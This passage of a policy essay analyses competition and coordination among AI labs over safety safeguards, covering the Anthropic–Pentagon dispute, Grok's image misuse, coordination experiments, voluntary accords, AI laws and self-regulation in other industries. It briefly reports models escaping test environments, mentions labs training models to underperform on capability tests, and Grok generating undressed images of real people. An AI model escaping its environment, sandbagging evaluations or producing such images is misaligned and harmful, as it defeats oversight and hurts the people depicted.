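The department's position was that the government alone should decide how to use its tools within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. In a later declaration, he based this claim on a meeting where Anthropic allegedly said the department would have to call to ask permission for an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The department says it doesn't intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according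 to the Miami Herald's *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

On February 24 Hegseth told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns, and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

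OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the contract has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's. The table compares the published terms.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Permits many military and intelligence uses, with two firm prohibitions | Permits "all lawful purposes", with limits |
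| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not independently direct weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| Technical control | Anthropic can't see the department's requests or change a model once the department has it | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own filters and has cleared staff involved |

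OpenAI's contract is worded more loosely than Anthropic's but gives OpenAI more technical control. Anthropic's prohibitions applied whether or not the use was legal, but the company had no means of enforcing them. OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on law and policy, which governments can change. OpenAI says the contract fixes today's standards in place, but in the wording it published, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a version date.

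Critics doubted the surveillance limits in particular. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to prevent mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof. On March 2 OpenAI added a clause that also covers personal data bought from commercial sellers. Public criticism, or the comparison with Anthropic, may have led OpenAI to strengthen the contract within days of signing it. OpenAI says it made the change to state its principles as clearly as possible.

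*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reported that by May 1 the department had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. The Miami Herald article says that officials hoped these deals would push Anthropic to give up its objections, which is how a buyer can drive a race to the bottom. But people briefed on the talks said that at least some of the companies received safeguards similar to those Anthropic had wanted. If so, those companies gave up less than the phrase "any lawful use" suggests.

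Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts, with conflicting results. On August 27, the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the law on supply chain risks. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under another law, finding "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). One of the three judges dissented.

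On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

The cases affect how much business other labs risk losing if they refuse Pentagon demands. Even the California court accepted that the department may buy from whichever company it likes, so a lab whose limits are unpopular can always lose the contract. If the label stands, the lab can also lose business with other military contractors. Anthropic argues that this exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk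 Ban*. Thayer (2026) defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

The dispute is good evidence that competition puts downward pressure on safety policies, but weaker evidence that the least restrictive lab sets the standard. Hegseth's threat to go elsewhere would have been empty without willing competitors. Yet Anthropic kept its two limits, and much of the pressure on it came from the government's power to punish, which ordinary customers don't have. Its rivals didn't treat the dispute only as an opportunity either. OpenAI told the government it opposed the designation, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

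### Grok's image rules

In early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The victims were mostly women, and some were children. Most competing image generators had stricter rules about pictures of real people than Grok did.

Grok's rivals did not loosen their policies to match its own. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission each opened investigations. X first limited image requests to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes, anywhere in the world. For newly generated images of that kind, it promised to block them only where they were illegal.

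The two measures show that the California effect has limits. Pressure from a few governments led X to change its editing rule for everyone, but X could still easily apply different image rules in different countries.

Grok's lax safeguards got xAI into trouble with regulators but didn't stop the Defense Department from confirming a deal with the company by May. The public reaction was strong partly because the harm was easy to see. Victims could find the pictures, and journalists could repeat the requests. A lab that weakened its biological filter would leave no such evidence, and regulators might not notice until something had gone wrong.

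### A race or a change of mind

Labs can loosen their rules at about the same time without racing, because they read the same research, test models of similar ability and deal with the same governments. If new evidence shows that a danger is smaller than they thought, all of them should loosen their rules. In a race, a lab lowers a safeguard even though it still believes the danger is as great as before.

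The labs' military policies show how hard it is to tell whether competition caused a policy change. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. The labs may have been competing for defense contracts, or they may both have concluded that democracies need AI for their defense, which is how OpenAI explains its wish to work with the military. The order of events fits both explanations.

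A lab's own risk estimates would be better evidence. If a lab publishes estimates before and after it weakens a safeguard, and the estimated risk hasn't fallen, it probably didn't weaken the safeguard because of new evidence about the danger. By this test, Anthropic's February 2026 revision looks more like a response to competition, because the company justified it by what less careful developers might do and did not argue that powerful AI had become less dangerous. But it was responding to the general state of the industry, and no particular rival had just lowered its safeguards.

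The safeguards a lab drops first can also help show whether it is responding to competition or has changed its mind about the risks. Under competitive pressure, a lab is likely to drop safeguards that delay a release or lose a big customer, even if it still takes the dangers they address seriously. If it has come to see a danger as smaller, it is likely to drop protections against that danger, even those that barely affect releases or sales. Outsiders can check this only if they know how much each safeguard delays releases or reduces sales, and labs rarely publish that.

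The most telling evidence would be how a lab responds when a rival becomes stricter. A lab that had loosened its rules only to keep up could tighten them again with less risk of falling behind, while a lab that had changed its mind about the danger would have no reason to. Anthropic's conditional promise to delay its most capable models would provide such a test, but its rivals have not yet met the condition.

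## How labs can agree on a common minimum

Anthropic has promised to delay its most capable models if its rivals are careful, which is in effect an offer that the rivals haven't taken up. If enough labs made and kept such promises, they would have a common minimum, a level of safeguards that none of them goes below. Experiments suggest that labs could fail to reach one even if they all wanted it.

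### A game in which nobody gains by cheating

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, turned Hirshleifer's weakest-link case into a game played for money. Each player chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without consulting the others. The number stood for effort. Each step up cost the player 10 cents, but each step up in the group's lowest number earned every player 20 cents. A player's earnings in a round were

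$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − $0.10 × (own number).

| Own choice | All others choose 7 | At least one other chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.10 |
| 4 | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | $0.70 | $0.70 |

Everyone earns the most when everyone chooses 7. A player who then drops to 6 saves 10 cents but loses 20, so no one gains by cheating. The only danger is that somebody else will choose a low number, out of caution or by mistake.

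*Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011) summarizes an experiment in which seven groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds and learned the lowest number chosen after each one. The lowest number never exceeded 4 in any group, and no group kept it above 1 for more than three rounds. In two groups it was 1 in every round. By the last round, more than three-quarters of the players were choosing 1 and earning 70 cents instead of $1.30.

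The players had no conflict of interest, but choosing 7 requires confidence that everyone else will choose it too. Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 then pays better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above 50%. A player with one partner has to be 50% sure of that partner, while a player with 14 others who decide independently has to be about 95% sure of each. Under the same assumptions, a lab with five rivals would have to be 87% sure of each one.

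### Costs, numbers and talk

Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a version in which higher numbers cost nothing, and 96% of the players eventually chose the maximum. When the researchers restored the cost, the groups that had just succeeded fell back to low numbers.

In *An experimental study of costly coordination*, Goeree and Holt (2005) varied the cost of effort more finely. They put students in pairs, with a new partner each round, and had them choose an effort between 110 and 170. Each student earned the lower of the pair's two efforts in cents, minus either 25% or 75% of their own effort. Average effort started near the middle of the range at both costs, but in the last three of ten rounds it was 159 at the lower cost and 126 at the higher. At either cost, students earned the most by matching their partner's effort, so a theory that considers only best responses predicts no difference.

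Goeree and Holt explain the difference with a rule that multiplies the number of players, n, by the cost of effort, c. Effort should rise if n × c is below 1 and fall if it is above 1. In groups of three, effort did rise at a cost of 0.1 and fall at 0.5. If the rule also held for labs, a safeguard that cost each lab a third of what it gained from a higher common minimum could spread between two labs but not among six.

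Talking helps less than one might expect. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit describe an experiment by Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann in which groups of nine announced their intended numbers before every round. Only one group in eight chose 7 unanimously in all eight rounds, though the others had some success.

An instruction from outside can work better. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit recruited 210 students for a similar game and gave some of them written instructions to choose the highest number. In groups that stayed together, this worked if a researcher also read the message aloud, so that each player knew all the others had heard it. When players changed groups every round, the instruction wasn't enough, and they reached the best outcome only with a cash bonus for success. In other experiments, a small bonus worked about as well as a large one. The economist Roberto Weber built large successful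 groups by starting with two players and adding others slowly.

Devetag and Ortmann (2006) argue in their survey of this research, *When and Why?*, that coordination failure is the exception both inside and outside the laboratory. The 1990 game was unusually hard, with a large group, few rounds and a choice of only seven numbers. Even in that game, pairs who stayed together reached the best outcome. In another study, players with 101 levels to choose from and twice as many rounds gradually chose higher levels. The frontier labs are few, deal with one another for years and can raise their safeguards in small steps, so on this evidence they have a better chance of coordinating than the groups of 1990. But those players all valued the lowest number equally, while labs don't, and a lab that thinks the danger is small may prefer a low common minimum even when it trusts its rivals completely.

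### When a lab would gain by breaking the agreement

In a prisoner's dilemma, each participant does better by cheating, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody cheated. The table compares this with a coordination problem like the number game, using invented payoffs for Lab A.

| Lab A's choice | Coordination problem: B keeps the safeguard | Coordination problem: B drops it | Prisoner's dilemma: B keeps the safeguard | Prisoner's dilemma: B drops it |
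|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the safeguard | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Drops the safeguard | 7 | 5 | 12 | 5 |

In the coordination problem, A wants to keep the safeguard if it expects B to do the same. The labs can solve this by reassuring each other, for example with a public standard, a common starting date and reliable information about what the others are doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance makes cheating more tempting, because A gets 12 by dropping the safeguard while B keeps it. In experiments with this game, players usually say they will cooperate but rarely do.

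A penalty for dropping the safeguard changes this. If the penalty is 3, A gets 9 instead of 12 by cheating while B keeps the safeguard, which is less than the 10 A gets by keeping it too. But if A expects B to cheat, A still does better by cheating (2 against 0). A modest penalty therefore turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each lab also needs reassurance that the other will keep the safeguard. A penalty above 5 makes keeping the safeguard A's best choice whatever B does. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, each penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

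A lab can judge whether promises would be enough to sustain an agreement by asking what it would do if it were certain that every rival would comply. Many labs would probably keep an inexpensive safeguard, such as a filter for dangerous biological content. But a lab that secretly kept working during a long pause in development could gain a decisive lead, so promises alone are unlikely to sustain a pause.

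Neither remedy is enough for the weak link in Varian's model, a lab that benefits too little from safety to want a high standard. Such a lab would honestly comply with a low common minimum but refuse a higher one. Other labs, customers or governments would have to pay or force it to do more.

### Anthropic's conditional promise

A lab that makes a conditional promise agrees to adopt a safety measure if the other labs verifiably adopt it too. This protects a careful lab from carrying the burden alone, and it gives rivals a reason to join, because the first lab must comply if they do.

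Anthropic's promise has this form, because it depends on strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model is careful. The condition is hard to meet because it covers every such competitor. Suppose Anthropic has five competitors with similar models and is 90% sure that each is careful. If these judgments are independent, it can be only about 59% sure that all five are. To be 90% sure of all five, it needs to be about 98% sure of each, even though it can't inspect their internal safeguards.

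Another weakness is that if OpenAI adopted the same wording, neither company would have to delay anything until it saw evidence of the other's precautions, so both could carry on as before without breaking their promises. Treaties often avoid this problem by taking effect on a single date, once a set number of countries have ratified them. Labs could likewise give their promises to an outside body, which would declare them all in force once enough labs had signed and passed an inspection.

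In July 2026, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the labs want a neutral party to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

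The statement doesn't call for any company to slow down now, and individuals signed it, so it doesn't bind their employers. It does suggest that people in rival companies see the problem partly as one of coordination. But they don't seem to expect everybody to comply without verification, since Nolan describes a need for it.

### A pause that starts with a test result

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who work on AI governance, have proposed that labs coordinate pauses around tests for dangerous abilities. For example, three labs might agree on a test of hacking ability and on the score that counts as dangerous. If Lab X's new model reaches that score, Lab X stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on models of similar ability. The labs then develop safeguards, which a tester they all accept tries to break. Each lab resumes work when its safeguards pass.

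Labs can accept this test without first agreeing on how dangerous the next generation of models will be. A company that expects little danger can sign because it expects never to have to pause. The test also sets a public trigger for the pause, which makes it harder for a lab to reinterpret the threshold under commercial pressure.

Testing is the weak point of an agreement to stop work when tests find dangerous capabilities. If labs run their own tests, the agreement rewards carelessness, because a lab that tests thoroughly may have to stop while one that tests carelessly finds nothing and carries on. An independent tester with the same access to every lab's models would remove much of the careless lab's advantage, provided the labs couldn't hide a model or train it to do badly on the test.

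The leader also has more to lose than the others. If Lab Y is three months behind and its models are well below the dangerous level, it can keep working during the pause and close the gap. Developers outside the agreement can catch up too. If open-weight models are five months behind the signatories, a three-month pause cuts the lead to two months, so the signatories' restrictions will protect people for less time before open-weight models catch up. The pause is worth the lost time only if the labs use it to make their models safer or to help defenders prepare.

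### A shared test and outside auditors

A common minimum for safeguards needs a definition that outsiders can check. FAR.AI published one, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, in July 2026 together with its test results. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the standard lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI included only attacks that at least some developers already defend against in products on the market. Version 1.0 covers a basic set of popular jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them, and FAR.AI intends to raise the standard as attacks and defenses improve.

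This design keeps the cost of complying fairly low because a lab can copy defenses that already work elsewhere, and the number experiments suggest that low cost matters a great deal. Publication also gives all labs the same target and lets each know that the others have seen it, as reading the instruction aloud did for the students. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard in their purchasing, use it to decide which models to test first, or refer to it in international talks.

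Passing is a modest achievement. FAR.AI treats failure as more informative than success, since a model that passes may still fail against a new attack. The standard covers attacks on a model's safeguards, but not whether a lab properly vets its exempt customers or protects its weights. A developer that publishes weights can't usefully meet the standard for long, because users can remove the safeguards.

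Auditors can read internal test results, check how many customers have exemptions and see whether staff act on alarms, none of which a public test shows. When labs make promises that depend on what their rivals do, a good audit gives them the evidence about each other that they otherwise lack. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's risk report as an outsider and checked one part of the lab's reasoning.

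Audits of several labs are easiest to compare if one auditor uses the same criteria for all of them. If each lab hires its own auditor, a lab can choose a lenient one or narrow what the audit covers, and "audited" will mean very different levels of protection. An auditor that depends on a single client for most of its income also has a reason to avoid reporting problems.

### The Frontier Model Forum

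The labs already have a place to work out common rules. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* records that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its purposes include safety research, best practices for frontier models, and sharing information with governments, academics and civil society. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities in their models. Labs need this kind of warning when a user banned by one moves to another.

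The forum has also produced shared vocabulary, such as the taxonomy of biological safeguards and the proposed severity scale for jailbreaks. A common scale lets labs compare jailbreaks, but it doesn't oblige them to fix those of a given severity.

As of 2025, the forum's members didn't include xAI, now SpaceXAI, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. So the forum included most of the companies with stronger safeguards but left out most of those whose models are likely to be the weakest link. It could still be a reasonable place to start. Weber's experiments suggest that a small group should first get used to cooperating and then admit newcomers one at a time, though the newcomers in his experiments wanted to join.

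### The White House accord

SpaceXAI did join the other large American developers in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, at the White House on September 29, 2026. The signatories were the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines for them, which the White House published on December 3.

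| Commitment in September | Deadline announced in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking by the model itself | Publish a roadmap by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff correct the problems it finds | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
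| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the auditors and the internal teams | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The passage on unintended hacking responds to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of incidents in which their models got out of test environments. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, as far as antitrust law allows.

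Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the main author of the Trump AI accord. According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the idea came from a conversation he had with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped win over the other guests. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, but neither company signed. No Chinese developer took part.

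Zuckerberg called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Like any text that every guest could accept within a week, the accord was bound to leave out the hard questions, and it sets no minimum level of protection. Each company chooses its own controls, and the auditor checks whether they work. A lab whose filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and one that aims for 50% could both comply.

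Enforcement is equally light. The accord creates no penalties, and its December deadlines don't include a date by which the auditors must finish their work. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as telling reporters that the companies are "really going to be policing each other". But under the accord the auditor reports to the company's own board, so rivals will learn what the auditor found only if the company publishes it. Amodei said the mechanism for dealing with the risks "is still under discussion", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

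The accord has some features that helped players in the experiments. All six companies signed the same public text on the same day, and they now have common dates. If all six hire serious auditors by New Year and publish comparable results, a lab could make a conditional promise with much better evidence about its rivals than it has today. The signatories also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which would also cover companies that did not sign.

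The government's own testing arrangements are less reassuring. In August 2026 the administration drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and declined to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics fear Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A lab can't aim for a standard it hasn't seen, and the labs that have seen this one can't be sure what the rest know. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI in the open.

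### How companies kept their earlier promises

The accord followed an earlier set of voluntary promises made at the White House. In 2023, fifteen companies made commitments to the Biden administration on testing, security and transparency, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

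In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on how well their public conduct matched their promises. OpenAI did best with 83%, and the average was 53%. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security without disclosing it, since Wang's team could credit only what was public. Other labs have the same difficulty, and a rival's promise gives them little reason to keep their own if they can't tell whether the rival is keeping it.

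The Seoul pledge of May 2024 committed companies to publishing a safety framework. The sixteen original signatories included xAI and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Britain's technology secretary said that in extreme cases the companies would also "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated".

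METR found in December 2025, ten months after the deadline the companies had accepted, that twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed had published a framework, and fewer than half had written down conditions for holding back a release. The pledge may still have helped, because only a few companies had a framework before Seoul, though the prospect of legislation also gave them a reason to write one.

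Z.ai's case shows how little a general promise can commit a company to. It signed the Seoul pledge, wasn't among METR's twelve, and later released GLM-5.3 with safeguards that were easy to defeat. Because the pledge let each company decide how much risk reduction was enough, Z.ai could still argue that it had kept its word.

### What the laws require of safeguards

Unlike a voluntary accord, a law can bind unwilling companies and punish those that break the rules. Three laws now apply to frontier developers or soon will, and all of them require more disclosure than protection.

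| | EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Documents and reports of serious incidents go to the EU's AI Office | A public framework, a report with each new model, and notice of critical incidents, normally within 15 days | A public framework and notice of incidents within 72 hours |
| Safeguards | The company must reduce severe risks to a level it has defined as acceptable, or not go ahead | The company must follow its own framework | The company must follow its own framework |
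| Main test of coverage | More than 10²⁵ computing operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Largely the same companies as in California |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European rules come closest to a minimum for safeguards. The AI Act obliges the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. Companies may sign the more detailed Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories have to test their safeguards against people trying to get around them, and they may not put a model on the market if they find the remaining risk unacceptable. They choose the level of acceptable risk themselves, but they have to justify that choice to the AI Office,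 which can object. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the act still applies to it.

SB 53 contains no such duty, so a company that wrote a weak framework and followed it would comply. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and their reports may reveal facts that auditors and rivals would miss.

New York nearly went further than California. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she and legislators had agreed to replace much of it with rules like California's and remove the ban. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

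Disclosure is more useful than it may look if labs mainly have a coordination problem. California's law gives every lab a public account of its rivals' safeguards and a reason to believe it, because a false statement can lead to a fine. But if a lab benefits from weak safeguards whatever its rivals do, knowing about theirs won't change its behavior, and a fine for breaking its own rules encourages it to write easy ones. Such a lab needs a rule about the safeguards themselves. For example, a legislature could require hosted models to pass a test like FAR.AI's, and a regulator could update the list of attacks as the labs' defenses improved.

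### Whom none of these laws reaches

Size limits leave out some capable developers. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters it uses at each step and D is the number of text fragments in its training data. A model with 40 billion active parameters and 20 trillion fragments would need

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

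That is about half of the European limit and a twentieth of the American one. A developer that distills a stronger model can build a more capable model with the same amount of computing, so the limits will miss a growing number of dangerous models as methods improve. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a serious risk, but only after noticing it. In California and New York, a small company with a very capable model is exempt from most of the duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

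Location also affects whether a developer is likely to comply. The EU's rules cover a foreign company that offers its model in Europe, including one that publishes the weights, and a large company with European customers has good reason to obey them. A developer in China with no offices or income in Europe or the United States has much less reason to obey, and officials would find it hard to collect a fine from it.

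None of the three laws can do much about a copy that someone has already downloaded. The regulator may punish the company that published the weights and so influence what it publishes next. But a person who removes the model's refusals and runs it at home is not a frontier developer, has no framework to follow and doesn't report to anyone.

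## How self-regulation fared in other industries

AI labs published their first safety frameworks in 2023, so nobody knows yet how well the labs will keep to them. Other industries have longer records, and in some of them one careless company could also undo the work of careful ones. Nuclear operators, chemical companies, DNA synthesis companies and European ports have all tried to hold the weakest firms to a common standard. These efforts worked better when firms faced consequences for falling short.

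### Nuclear operators as hostages of one another

On March 28, 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and the operators misread their instruments. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. The crew there dealt with it in time, but nobody made sure that other plants learned from the incident. In December 1979, the utilities that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants.

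In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why nuclear utilities accepted self-regulation after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The accident released little radiation, but it damaged public confidence in every reactor in the country. Another accident anywhere might have ended the industry, so even the best-run utilities had a stake in how safely the worst-run ones operated. Federal law also requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, up to a limit that is now more than $150 million per reactor.

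About every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers from other utilities visits each plant and watches the crews work. INPO grades the plant and keeps its report confidential, but the utilities' chief executives learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare. Rees thought embarrassment in front of peers was a strong motive. The utilities also have a financial motive, because their jointly owned insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

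Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a damning letter, and the company's top executives left. In Rees's account, INPO's influence depends on the regulator, because a utility that ignores its peers can expect the government to step in.

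American reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. It's hard to tell how much INPO contributed to this. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. The government also tightened its own rules after the accident, and in the 1990s competition in electricity markets began to reward plants that ran without interruption.

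Peers and federal inspectors visited Davis-Besse, the plant with the earlier valve problem, for years but did not catch corrosion in the reactor's lid before it became severe. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of the lid's steel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the high-pressure water.

The utilities of 1979 were regional monopolies, an advantage most industries lack. A utility could tell another how to run a plant safely without losing customers to it, and state regulators usually let utilities recover the cost of safety measures through electricity prices.

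### Chemical companies that checked themselves

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Like the nuclear utilities, chemical companies feared that the public would blame the whole industry. Canadian producers started a program called Responsible Care in 1985, and in 1988 the main American trade association made it a condition of membership.

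Members had to adopt codes of practice on subjects including pollution, worker safety and accident prevention. But each company assessed its own progress, no outsider checked its assessment, and the association didn't expel companies that fell behind. A member could therefore benefit from the program's reputation without following the codes.

The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for roughly 3,600 plants and 1,500 companies, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, which alone isn't a mark against the program, since they had the most to improve. But after joining, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

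This comparison doesn't show whether the members would have done even worse without the program. The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of membership from the kind of plant that tended to join, they predicted whether a plant would be in the program from the characteristics of its owner's other plants, which should have no direct effect on its own pollution. By their estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of that decline.

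The same two economists got a very different result for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013). They applied a similar method to 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2005 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people and gets less attention.

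So the same program, which had no penalties, seems to have worked only where companies had their own reasons to be careful. If AI labs are similar, voluntary promises will do more to prevent public embarrassments, such as a chatbot that insults its users, than to maintain a biological filter whose failure may go unnoticed.

In the 2000s the association began requiring outside auditors to certify each member's management system, so a company could no longer simply declare that it complied. But an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing pollution without showing that pollution fell. The data in the two pollution studies end too early to show whether certification helped. There is encouraging evidence from another program, ISO 14001, an environmental standard that involves outside audits. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), a study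 of more than 3,000 American plants, found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than they otherwise would have.

### DNA makers and the 1918 influenza virus

Companies that make synthetic DNA have a problem more like that of the AI labs, because the main danger is what a customer might do with the product. A researcher sends in a genetic sequence, and the company builds the DNA and ships it. To prevent misuse, the company can check whether the sequence resembles that of a dangerous pathogen and who the customer is.

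The DNA synthesis industry had its first scandal in 2006, when a reporter for the *Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, partly to lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 2026).

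In 2009 the gene synthesis industry came close to a race to the bottom. A group of German firms was drafting a code that required human experts to review suspicious orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then proposed a fully automatic check against a fixed list, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many firms already did better, and the two companies withdrew the plan within months, although no law prohibited it. That November both helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required human review much like the German code.

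The gene synthesis consortium's five founders held 80% of the market, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports that its members still have most of the world's capacity. But EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) counts only 23 members in 2022, and roughly 200 companies make gene-length DNA today. Market share is the better measure of how far a standard reaches among ordinary customers, but the number of companies outside the consortium matters more for someone who wants dangerous DNA, because that person needs only one seller.

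Membership also didn't guarantee that screening worked. To join, a company had to demonstrate its screening, but EBRC, an American research consortium, found that the IGSC did not require any later test.

Researchers at MIT tested the whole system in October 2023 (date from an article carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center). With the FBI's approval, they placed orders with 38 companies for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Kevin Esvelt, who led the team, told a Senate committee that 36 of the companies shipped DNA, enough to make the virus three times over (Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*).

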